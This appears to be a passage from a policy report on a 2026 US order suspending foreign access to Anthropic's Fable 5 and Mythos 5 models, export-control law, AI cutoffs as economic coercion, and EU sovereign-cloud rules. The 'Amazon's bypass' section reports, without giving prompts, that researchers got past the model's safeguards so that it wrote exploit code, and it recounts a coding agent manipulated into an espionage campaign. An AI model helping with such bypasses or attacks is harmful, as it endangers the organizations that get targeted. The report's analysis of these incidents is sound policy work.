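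Treating the use of a model as an export was also new. Export law covers sending technology abroad and "deemed exports", which are releases of controlled technology or source code to foreigners inside the United States. If a Portuguese engineer in Seattle reads controlled source code, American law treats that as an export to Portugal. The Lisbon accountant sends a lease and gets text back without seeing any code, and the model's parameters stay in the data center. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, BIS told companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. This suggests that the bill's sponsors thought BIS didn't already have that power.

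The Biden administration had come closest to controlling AI models in January 2025, with the AI Diffusion Rule. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, the rule's new control category covered the parameters of certain advanced closed models and exempted models whose parameters anyone can download. The rule also capped exports of AI chips country by country. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, saying it "stifled American innovation". In June 2026 the same administration went further than the rule's controls on who could hold a copy of a model, by restricting who could use one.

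Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* expects Commerce to argue that access to a model can give away some of its technology through distillation, in which someone asks the model an enormous number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of distillation, so it would be awkward for the company to deny that access can have this effect. The essay responds that a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct source code from an ordinary finished program, yet the regulations don't treat giving such a program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has raised the possibility that a single answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to build a controlled item. Lutnick's letter, however, restricted the models and did not mention particular answers.

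Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to have the order struck down. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may leave the court with little to decide. The order's legal weakness did not help customers in the meantime, because Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied within hours. Any provider would probably do the same, since it can challenge an order afterward but risks heavy penalties for ignoring one.

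### Amazon's bypass

The suspension followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The administration gave Anthropic little written explanation. According to Axios, officials said the company had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem. Kessler would not confirm or deny to Congress that Amazon's chief executive had called the White House. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

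The government had good reason to worry about Fable 5 in general. Its safeguards keep the public from using the full abilities of Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. In November 2025, Anthropic had also disclosed that a group sponsored by the Chinese state manipulated its coding agent into running an espionage campaign against roughly thirty organizations. Woodward and Rogoyski describe this as the first publicly reported large-scale cyberattack that AI carried out largely by itself. If attackers found a way to get Mythos 5's full abilities out of Fable 5, switching the model off later would not undo what they had already done.

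Anthropic replied that Amazon's method fell far short of that. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the evening of the order, said the company had seen the model find only a few minor, already known flaws. Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own teams had spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable 5's safeguards, and nobody had found a bypass that broadly unlocked its hacking abilities. Anthropic argued that if one narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, no leading company could release one.

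Anthropic has much the better case on the bypass itself. It named the models and the tasks, and Kessler offered Congress nothing comparable. He did say the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation assesses such risks. Anthropic says researchers from that center have since tested both the original and the new safeguards and consider them extraordinarily strong, which would be hard to reconcile with an emergency order. A group of cybersecurity leaders organized by Alex Stamos also urged the administration to reverse course.

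The wider disagreement is harder to settle, because Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal bypass. It relies on making bypasses difficult to develop and on catching misuse quickly, which is why it keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days. That is a reasonable strategy for a company, but a government responsible for power grids and banks may reasonably accept less risk. The two sides had no agreed measure of how serious a bypass is. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The measure would score a bypass on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps, and how easily attackers could find and use it.

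Fable 5 returned with a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The filter also stops more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and a share of Anthropic's computing power for the testers' research. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, but Anthropic had offered much more by the end of June than at the beginning.

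### What customers abroad lost

Fable 5 was suspended after three days on sale, so few firms had probably come to depend on it. Opus 4.8, Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models kept working. The Lisbon accountant would have gone back to the model she was using the previous weekend.

Firms that had connected the new model to their own software had more to do. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, singles out systems that automatically adopt the latest model. It advises clients to find every internal tool that might call Fable 5, including through other vendors, and to check their contracts and data rules before sending the work to a different model.

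There is little evidence of actual harm. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports the British MP Al Carns's statement that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5, but it names no hospital and describes no interrupted treatment. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access with no warning and no remedy under their contracts. This is a fair description of their legal position, but it doesn't show how much harm the loss caused.

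Foreign organizations that used Mythos 5 to defend their networks probably lost the most, because no other model matched it. Axios described allies' cyber capabilities as "stunted by the loss". These organizations also waited longest to regain access, since the June 26 exemption went to American organizations, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign Glasswing partners when the controls ended. The original order made no exception for Britain, even though a British institute had helped test the model.

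The order therefore shows that the US government can cut off every foreign customer from an AI model in one evening, without a vote in Congress or public notice. It is much weaker evidence of what a cutoff aimed at one country would do. The suspension lasted under three weeks, good substitutes stayed on sale, and Washington asked no foreign government for anything in return for access. It also affected American customers, which gave both the administration and Anthropic a reason to settle quickly. An order against Portugal alone would not create that pressure at home, and it would be easier to carry out because providers already block customers by country.

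### Reactions in Europe and Washington

European politicians mostly treated the order as a warning. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said others can unplug infrastructure they control. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, said Europe can't keep building on access that a foreign government can switch off overnight. Her German colleague Sergey Lagodinsky wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom.

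Former British security minister Tom Tugendhat used the episode to criticize Britain for putting AI safety ahead of building competitive AI. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, talked about drones and cybersecurity and called AI capability "the central question for our national security and defense". Five days after the order, with both models still unavailable, Trump and the other G7 leaders met AI executives in Evian, France, including OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis.

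Some of the sharpest criticism came from Trump's side. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, wrote that the United States would depart from its strategy of favoring innovation "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that unilateral control might give Washington more leverage for now but push allies away from American AI later. His prediction is plausible, but allies can move away from American AI only if they have an alternative.

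### Who decides on new models now?

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary process for developers to give the government access to new AI models for up to 30 days before release. Developers may also work with the government to choose trusted partners who get early access. The order says it doesn't authorize mandatory licensing of new models.

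The release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 after the suspension looked a good deal like licensing. At the administration's request, OpenAI launched the model on June 26 only to a small group of partners whose names it had given the government. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a wider launch. The administration had issued no legal order against OpenAI, but it had just pulled a competitor's models off the market. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they stayed out of the voluntary process. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, concludes that the process is voluntary "in name only".

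CNBC reported in July that the White House would also use Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, to approve the partner lists for Project Glasswing and for OpenAI's similar program, Daybreak. A White House official denied that the White House approves releases and said that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* sides with CNBC's sources. The official may be right about the law, but a company that has watched the Fable 5 shutdown will treat a White House request almost as an order.

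The administration finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports, citing sources, that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, does not clearly define either term, and leaves out open models. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on August 3 to ask who decides and how a developer can appeal. They warned that unpredictable restrictions could drive businesses and governments toward Chinese models.

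For customers abroad, this system mainly means delay. A review before release doesn't interrupt access to models people already use, but American partners may have the newest model weeks before anyone in Lisbon does. A few weeks hardly matter for most office work, but they matter more in cybersecurity, where the first organizations to get a model can find and fix their own weaknesses before others know about them.

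Foreign governments have also had trouble getting new models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them. A senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems first. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, which had tested Fable 5 before its launch a few months earlier.

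The *Telegraph* reported that by October 11 the administration had reversed itself and companies could again give the institute early access. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), the Straits Times article that relayed the report, had no confirmation from the White House or either company. Two days later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown whether the framework rules out sharing models with foreign governments. Britain has the best-funded government institute of this kind, so other countries are unlikely to get easier terms.

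On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. This time no government ordered the pause, so there is no license for a foreign customer to seek and no order to challenge in court.

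## How much pressure a cutoff can exert

Cutting off an AI service puts pressure on a user country only if that country would lose more than the government ordering the cutoff, and could not quickly find a replacement. The economist Albert Hirschman explained the reasoning in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Both partners gain from trade, so either can threaten to stop it, but the threat is stronger against the partner that gains more and would struggle to trade elsewhere. In 1938 more than half of Bulgaria's trade was with Germany, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2 percent of Germany's. Barry Eichengreen (2026) describes Hirschman's "influence effect" as the way a dominant state can arrange its trade so that disruptions hurt its partners more than itself.

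Hirschman considered pairs of countries. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) examines networks, which tend to grow around a few hubs. A state that controls a hub can watch what passes through it or shut others out, provided it has legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions able to use that authority. One of the paper's cases is SWIFT, the Belgian messaging network that banks use for international payments. The EU made SWIFT disconnect listed Iranian banks in 2012, and most regained access only in 2016, after the nuclear deal. The other case is the internet, where the United States had authority over the main companies and used it to collect information, but in 2019 lacked the institutions to shut others out. The June 2026 order against Anthropic suggests that this is changing, though its legal basis is contested.

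### Why a small rival matters

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2024), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, explain why good replacements are often missing. Large scale makes the dominant country's firms better and cheaper, so buyers choose them, and the alternatives stay poor because few people use them. Scale therefore increases both the benefits of the trade and the harm from losing it.

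A standard formula from trade economics gives a sense of the size. If foreign firms that one government controls receive a share *s* of a country's spending on AI, losing them multiplies the effective price of AI by

(1 − *s*)^(−1/(σ − 1))

where σ measures how readily customers switch. At a σ of 5, an illustrative value, a provider that raises its price by 1 percent loses about 5 percent of its sales relative to its rivals. Losing suppliers with half the market would then raise the effective price by 19 percent. Losing suppliers with 80 percent would raise it by 50 percent, and with 90 percent by 78 percent.

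So a country gains a lot from the first rival outside the sender's control. Cutting the dominant suppliers' share from 90 to 80 percent lowers the price rise by 28 percentage points, while cutting it from 50 to 40 percent lowers it by only about 5. But the formula gives the price rise after customers have finished adjusting, and most of the pressure comes in the weeks or months before that.

### A simple estimate of the loss

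The loss during those weeks is roughly

yearly output × share that depends on the service × fraction of that output lost while switching × switching time in years

If a country has yearly output of 1 trillion, 10 percent of it depends on foreign AI, and firms lose 30 percent of that part until they have switched, a cutoff reduces output at a rate of 30 billion a year. The total loss is about 2.5 billion, or 0.25 percent of a year's output, if switching takes 30 days, and about 14.8 billion, or 1.5 percent, if it takes 180 days. For an economy the size of Portugal's, at around 300 billion euros, the losses would be about 0.7 billion and 4.4 billion euros.

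These inputs are invented, and the first two are probably too high for any country today, since payrolls have hardly moved. The formula also assumes that the fraction lost stays constant until the last day. If firms recovered steadily, the loss would be half as large. But it leaves out losses at firms that don't use AI themselves but are waiting for an accountant or software supplier that does.

The **share** that depends on AI can be much larger than what the country spends on it. In the bookkeeper example, spending 30 on AI buys work that used to cost 100, and the accountant's whole service may be late without it.

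The **fraction lost** depends mainly on who is still there to do the work. If the Lisbon accountant kept her bookkeeper to check the AI's entries, he can make them himself, though more slowly, but if she dismissed him, the entries don't get made. Staff who stay may also be out of practice. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* looked at colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centers, before and after doctors there began using AI to spot growths. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop.

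The **switching time** depends on people, software and spare capacity. A dismissed bookkeeper may have another job, and if firms have hired few juniors for years, there may be nobody to replace him. A company that has built its software around one provider has to rewrite its prompts, retest the results and often renegotiate contracts. It could do this in days if only one provider disappeared. If an order covered every American provider, the company and its competitors would all need a replacement at once, and the remaining providers might not have enough chips to serve them.

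Dismissing staff and building everything around one provider raises all three factors together. If each doubles, the loss grows eightfold, from 2.5 billion to nearly 20 billion. A country also can't stockpile an AI model's answers as it does oil or gas, because they can't be produced before anyone has asked the questions.

### Which cutoffs hurt at once

A sender can withhold the service itself or something further up the supply chain.

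| What the sender withholds | When it starts to hurt | What keeps working |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access to a model | At once | Other providers' models and models on local machines |
| Updates and support for installed software | Within months | The installed version |
| New AI chips | As machines age or demand grows | Chips already in the country |
| Chipmaking equipment | Over several years | Existing factories, as long as parts and servicing last |

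Software that stops receiving updates still runs, but it becomes less secure as attackers learn its weaknesses. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that AI systems may be finding flaws faster than organizations can fix them. That would shorten the time a country could safely keep using an old version.

A chip embargo works more slowly. If a country's use of AI doubled every year, a frozen stock of chips would cover half of what it wanted after one year and a quarter after two, even if no chips failed. Better software could offset some of the shortfall. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points out that developers now improve models through more efficient algorithms and inference as well as computing power, and that smuggling also weakens the controls.

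China is the main test of the slower measures, because the United States has restricted its access to advanced chips since 2022. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) reports that by July 2025, limits on equipment had slowed Chinese chipmaking, but limits on chips had not prevented China from producing competitive models. In June 2026, David Feith testified that Nvidia's leading AI chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) concludes that controls can delay China but can't secure a lasting American lead.

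Part of the reason is that the embargo has gaps. A report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP found that China was still the largest market for chipmaking equipment. Chinese companies also bought large volumes of advanced chips legally, used others through foreign clouds and got servicing for restricted machines. Cutting off remote access is much better suited to winning a dispute within a month than even a tight embargo, which gives the target years to adapt.

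### What the sender loses

Suppose the country in the estimate spends 1 percent of its output, or 10 billion a year, on AI from the sender's firms. A 30-day cutoff would cost those firms about 0.8 billion in sales and the country about 2.5 billion. If the sender's economy is 30 trillion, about the size of the American one, the target would lose about 90 times as large a share of its output as the sender. The sender's actual loss would be smaller, because its firms can use the idle chips to serve other customers while computing power is scarce.

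The same calculation gives a ratio of only 4.5 for a target with output of 20 trillion, roughly that of the EU, so big markets are much harder to coerce. The sender's losses also fall on a few companies that can lobby their government to end the cutoff, while the target's losses are spread over thousands of firms.

The lasting cost comes from customers who don't return. If a fifth of the customers who were cut off never came back, the sender's firms would lose 2 billion a year, and within five months that loss would exceed the sales lost from the cutoff itself. Customers in other countries might also leave, fearing they would be next. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's valuations depend on worldwide adoption of their best models.

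Chip exports provide better evidence of customers leaving. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in 2025 after the US government restricted a chip it had designed for China. Washington later allowed sales again, but Beijing then told Chinese firms not to buy, according to Brookings. *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026) cites an August 2026 survey by the US-China Business Council, in which 82 percent of firms with delayed export licenses said a Chinese or other non-American supplier was ready to take the order. The council represents exporters who want faster licenses, so the figure may overstate how good those substitutes are.

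### Do ad hoc controls help China?

Several critics of the June order think Chinese companies will gain customers from it. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, expect a lasting loss of trust and report that rivals immediately advertised that they were free from American controls. Niels Provos, a former head of security teams at Google and Stripe, said the policy gave companies everywhere an incentive to use cheaper Chinese open-weight models, according to Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window*. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, thinks the policy also strengthens other governments' plans for their own AI.

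The order's abruptness did the administration particular harm because it has a program to promote exports of American AI. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, told Axios that the administration's strategy no longer mattered to decision-makers (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). A published rule with known thresholds would at least have let foreign customers judge their risk.

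The argument is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that many customers switched. Fortune (2026) reported on June 16, four days after the order, that Chinese models held the top four places on OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers. Because the report came so soon, the ranking mostly reflects price and quality rather than the order. Developers on OpenRouter can also change models far more easily than a bank can, and firms with long contracts may take a year or more to move.

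### What a user country can threaten in return

The EU's strongest means of retaliation is restricting access to its market. Its anti-coercion instrument, a regulation in force since December 2023, applies when another country uses or threatens trade or investment measures to force a policy choice on the EU or a member state. The EU can then impose tariffs, limit trade in services, exclude companies from public contracts and restrict intellectual property rights. For example, it could restrict American cloud companies in response to a cutoff of American AI.

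The instrument is slow, though. The European Commission normally has up to four months to examine a case. The member states then have about eight weeks to decide by qualified majority whether it amounts to coercion, before talks with the other country begin. A response could easily take more than six months, by which time most firms would have found a replacement or gone without. The instrument also might not cover an order like the one in June, which came with no demand on any foreign government. It is most useful as a deterrent against an open threat.

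Chipmaking equipment gives a few countries another way to exert pressure. American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, puts the American share of value added in this industry at 41 percent, with Europe and Japan at 24 percent each. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. If the Netherlands stopped supplying them, future American AI chips would be at risk. But most of these machines go to TSMC in Taiwan and other Asian factories, Europe's own chip supply would suffer, and ASML depends on American parts that Washington could withhold. A Dutch cutoff would also take years to have an effect, far longer than the hours it takes to lose access to AI.

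A host country has leverage over the data centers on its soil. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, list electricity, water, chips and skilled workers among the points where one state can degrade another's AI capability. Germany could threaten to cut power to American data centers in Frankfurt, for instance. A cutoff would hurt German customers first, so a government seems unlikely to order one except in an extreme case.

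Portugal can threaten little on its own. Its leverage comes from EU membership, so it depends on persuading enough other members that a dispute over, say, a Portuguese tax is worth a trade conflict.

### China as target and as sender

The United States can't gain much by threatening to withdraw its AI models from China, because OpenAI and Anthropic already exclude Chinese customers. Its leverage comes from chips, equipment and rented computing power. Kurland's *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (2026) describes a Commerce Department rule that restricts Chinese users' remote access to advanced computing. It is unclear how firmly Washington will use these controls. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, compares trading them away in deals with enforcing them strictly, and predicts a policy in between.

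China can also exert strong pressure in return by restricting rare earths, the metals in the powerful magnets that cars, drones and weapons need. It refines about 90 percent of the world's supply. In April 2025 it began to require export licenses for several of them, and within weeks carmakers were short of magnets. Ford stopped production at a Chicago plant for a week. The American ban on chip-design software followed in May. Neither side could quickly replace what the other was withholding, and both backed down in a truce that ended the software ban and restored rare-earth shipments.

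China has less power over foreign users of its open-weight models than the United States has over customers of its closed ones. Once the accountant's software supplier has downloaded a Chinese model, Beijing can't switch it off. It can stop the release of the next version, but the harm would be gradual, as when software stops getting updates. Customers who use a Chinese company's own online service, however, could lose access in an evening.

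Beijing seems to be moving toward keeping its best models at home. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes an emerging system in which developers could release basic models freely, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China. *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (Fedasiuk, 2026) also predicts that the most powerful Chinese models will stop being freely downloadable. A country that adopted Chinese models to escape American controls could then become subject to Chinese ones. If it ran those models on American cloud services or couldn't buy chips without an American license, it would be exposed to both governments.

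Liu and Yang (2025) find in *International Power* that governments act on this logic. When relations worsen and countries expect disputes, they adjust their trade to gain more power over each other. Clayton and colleagues add that each country can protect itself by depending less on the dominant power, but if they all do so without coordinating, they break up world trade more than is good for any of them.

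### Does economic coercion work?

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and colleagues (Peterson Institute, third edition, 2007), is the best-known count of how often sanctions succeed. It covers 174 cases since the First World War and classes 34 percent as at least partly successful. The rate was about half when the sender wanted only a modest change of policy. The political scientist Robert Pape rechecked an earlier edition in 1997 and accepted only 5 of its 40 successes, because in most of the others force had decided the outcome or the target had never really conceded.

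Both counts leave out threats that work without being carried out. Canada gave up its digital services tax within days of Trump breaking off trade talks, and such cases seldom appear in lists of sanctions. Governments mostly have to carry out their threats when the target has already decided to resist, so the record understates how well coercion works.

The closest precedent for losing an essential input is Germany's loss of Russian gas. Germany got more than half of its gas imports from Russia in 2021. In March 2022, economists including Rüdiger Bachmann and David Baqaee estimated that a sudden stop would cost Germany between 0.5 and 3 percent of output, a range that includes the 180-day loss in the AI example. By September, Russia had stopped pipeline deliveries to Germany. Germany avoided a collapse by importing gas from elsewhere and using less, and it increased its military aid to Ukraine.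 Gazprom, the Russian state gas company, lost most of its European sales and in 2023 made its first annual loss in more than 20 years.

When Russia cut off its gas, Germany had full storage tanks, several months of warning and a mild winter. A country that lost access to AI services might have none of these advantages. But Russia probably failed more because it wanted a change in security policy, which few governments will make to save 1 or 2 percent of output. They may well drop a tax that raises less than 0.1 percent of their revenue. A threat to cut off AI access is therefore more likely to work in disputes over taxes or data rules than in a war.

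The threat of a cutoff can be implicit. At the G7 summit in June, Commerce Secretary Lutnick proposed giving "trusted partners" privileged access to the newest models. Granados Hernández, of the Center for European Policy Analysis, warns that allies would then compete for a place on a list that Washington could change at will. A government that wanted to stay on the list might drop a token tax without being asked.

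## Sovereign cloud services and the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

A government that fears the US could cut off its AI services can buy from a company outside American control, or from an American company on terms that make a US cutoff order harder to carry out. American cloud companies sell the second option as "sovereign cloud", a label with no fixed meaning. The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would set rules for when public bodies can use such a product and when they need a European company.

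### What American companies sell

*The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) sorts these products largely by who runs them. In some, the American company owns and runs the cloud but adds technical controls, such as keeping data in the region. In others, a local company runs the American company's software. In France, for example, S3NS, controlled by the defense group Thales, runs Google's cloud software. The table compares three of the best-known offers, based on the companies' published commitments.

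| | AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Microsoft's European commitments | Google's disconnected cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who operates it | Amazon's European subsidiaries, with staff living in the EU | Microsoft, with a European board overseeing it | The customer, a local partner or Google |
| Who can hold the encryption keys | The customer or Amazon | The customer or Microsoft | The customer |
| Who can stop updates | Amazon, though staff in the EU have a copy of the source code | Microsoft, though it keeps a copy of its code in Switzerland | Google |
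| After a US cutoff order | Amazon has promised to challenge it, and built the cloud to run apart from its other regions | Microsoft has promised to challenge it, and European partners could use the Swiss copy | Installed software keeps running, without new versions or support |

The promises to go to court don't remove the risk. Meinhardt and colleagues read them as an admission that American law still applies, since a company wouldn't need to contest an order that didn't apply to it. Chavez writes that a sanctions order overrides any contract, so these products can at most delay a cutoff, make it visible and give the customer grounds to fight it.

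The copies of source code are also untested. Engineers could use them to fix faults for a while, but they would have to maintain an enormous system without most of the people who wrote it. American export rules can apply to American software abroad, so a European partner that used Microsoft's copy in Switzerland against the US government's wishes might face penalties.

On June 10, 2025, Anton Carniaux, Microsoft's legal affairs director in France, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry into public procurement. Senators asked whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without France's agreement. He said he could not, but added that such a transfer had never happened.

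Microsoft's customers can keep their encryption keys outside its cloud and withdraw access to them at any time, which makes their stored files unreadable to Microsoft. This protects archived files much better than data sent to an AI service, which has to process unencrypted text.

Google's disconnected version protects best against a sudden cutoff, because Google has no connection through which to switch it off. But the customer has to house the chips, keep enough of them for its busiest hours and install each new model itself. Meinhardt and colleagues note that sovereign versions in general cost more and are harder to run than the ordinary cloud.

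### France's ownership test

France already has stricter rules. Its cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, evaluates cloud services and awards a security label called SecNumCloud to those that pass. Since 2022 the label has also covered ownership. The cloud company must have its head office in the EU and process customers' data there. No single non-European shareholder may hold more than 24 percent of the company, and non-European shareholders together may not hold more than 39 percent. Under government policy, French state bodies that put particularly sensitive data on a commercial cloud must use a service with this label or an equivalent.

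The label doesn't require European software. S3NS runs Google's technology but obtained the label in December 2025 because Thales controls the company and S3NS's own staff operate the machines. An American court can order Google to hand over data, but Google doesn't hold S3NS's customer data. Google could still stop sending updates.

Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* names SecNumCloud as a model for the European Commission's June 3, 2026, proposal, which would apply similar tests across the EU.

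### Four levels of assurance

The European Commission wants to sort cloud services for public bodies into four "Union assurance levels", each of which includes the requirements of the lower levels. The criteria below come from its *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026).

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Company, equipment and data in the EU | Staff and technical support in the EU too | Staff must also be EU citizens | As level 3 |
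| Ownership | Any | Any, if safeguards prevent foreign interference | European control, or control from an approved country | European control only |
| Software | Must meet current security standards | Foreign software allowed, with code audits and a plan for replacing it | As level 2 | No foreign control over its design, upkeep or future |
| Chips and other hardware | No rule on origin | No rule on origin | No rule on origin | No rule on origin |
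| Who checks | The cloud company itself | Independent auditor | Independent auditor | Independent auditor |

Even at level 1, a foreign-controlled company would have to guarantee that its home country has no law requiring it to report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. China has such a law, so the rule would probably exclude Chinese-controlled clouds altogether.

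The proposed act's test of European control is looser than France's in that it sets no fixed cap on foreign shareholdings. Auditors would examine every shareholder with at least 5 percent, along with vetoes, loans and long-term supply contracts. If an American fund held a passive 30 percent stake in a company, the company would lose its French SecNumCloud label, but its level under the act might not change.

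Under the European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), every public body would need at least level 1. Each member state would have a year to list the public activities that matter for public order, in areas such as health, energy, policing and defense, and assign each one level 2, 3 or 4. The Commission could set the level itself if it thought a country had chosen one that was too low. It expects that most public services will not need the highest levels.

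A public body could buy an unrecognized service if no suitable recognized one existed, if a similar tender in the past year had drawn no suitable bids, or if compliance would cost disproportionately more. The cost exception could cover many purchases, because sovereign services usually cost more and the act doesn't define "disproportionate".

Level 2 is the hardest to interpret. An American-owned company would have to show that its safeguards *prevent* its home country from seeing customers' data, disrupting the service or making the company enforce foreign sanctions. Read literally, no American company could pass, for the reason Carniaux gave the Senate. Yet the level plainly allows for foreign-owned applicants, and the law firm Pinsent Masons thinks existing American sovereign clouds may qualify at the lower and intermediate levels. The auditors and national authorities would have to decide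 how much protection counts as prevention.

The authority in the country where the cloud company has its main EU office would make that decision. Other countries could object within 60 days, and the Commission would settle any remaining disputes. Without this check, companies could pick a lenient country, much as providers can choose their lead privacy regulator under the GDPR.

### How a non-European company could reach level 3

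Article 18 lets the Commission approve countries whose companies may apply for level 3. (The annex cites Article 19, apparently by mistake.) The country must meet all of these conditions:

- The EU has decided that it protects personal data adequately.
- It has no powers over the cloud company that conflict with EU limits on access to non-personal data.
- It has no measures that could force the company to disrupt its service or enforce sanctions, unless EU or national law accepts them.
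- It does not obstruct the supply of the latest technology.
- It keeps its cloud market open to European companies and gives them equal access to public contracts.

The United States has an adequacy decision, but it covers only companies that join the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. The country would fail the third condition under its present sanctions and export-control laws, and the June order against Anthropic would make it hard to argue that it meets the fourth. Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, with which the Commission discussed its plans, look like better candidates. But they also have sanctions and export controls, so the Commission would have to interpret the third condition generously to approve any country. It could withdraw an approval if a country's laws changed.

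Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* concludes that a company's level would depend more on its corporate structure and home jurisdiction than on its engineering. American companies could improve their safeguards and still not get past level 2.

### One AI assistant at each level

Suppose Portugal's social security office wants an AI assistant that reads claimants' letters and drafts replies.

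At **Level 1**, the office uses an American model in an American company's data center in Spain. The US government can order the company to hand over the letters or end the service the same evening. It can also stop software updates and sales of new chips. The office can sue its supplier in the EU, but winning wouldn't bring the assistant back during a cutoff.

At **Level 2**, the office moves to the sovereign version of the same company's service. EU-based staff run it, the company can't use the letters to train an American model, and an auditor has checked that a plan exists for replacing American software. The American parent company must still obey American orders. The US government therefore keeps all four legal powers, but to use them it would have to get past European staff and technical barriers, probably in public.

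At **level 3**, a European company runs the assistant, perhaps on American cloud software. The US government has no American operator to order, so it can't easily obtain the letters or switch the assistant off. It can block updates and new chips, which would do damage over months rather than hours.

The office might have to accept a weaker model, because the European company would need the model's parameters on its own machines. It would probably choose a European or open-weight model, unless an American provider agreed to license its model on these terms.

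**Level 4** also requires the software to be free of foreign control. This may currently be impossible for AI, because nearly all AI data centers in Europe use American chips. The origin of the chips doesn't matter under the act, but Nvidia controls the driver software its chips need to work. No service on Nvidia chips could pass unless auditors treated the drivers as part of the hardware.

The act also leaves unclear whether a model's parameters count as software. EU law defines software as computer code, and parameters are numbers that code uses. If parameters count, a level 4 assistant might not be able to use an American or Chinese open-weight model unless a European company had taken over the model's development. If they don't, the assistant could run on a model made entirely abroad. Either way, the US government could block sales of new chips.

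At every level, American intelligence agencies could try to tap networks from outside, and the US government could sanction the office or its supplier. Even a European-owned supplier might drop the office for fear of sanctions, as the Dutch company ProcoliX dropped the International Criminal Court.

### Does it help to change the owner?

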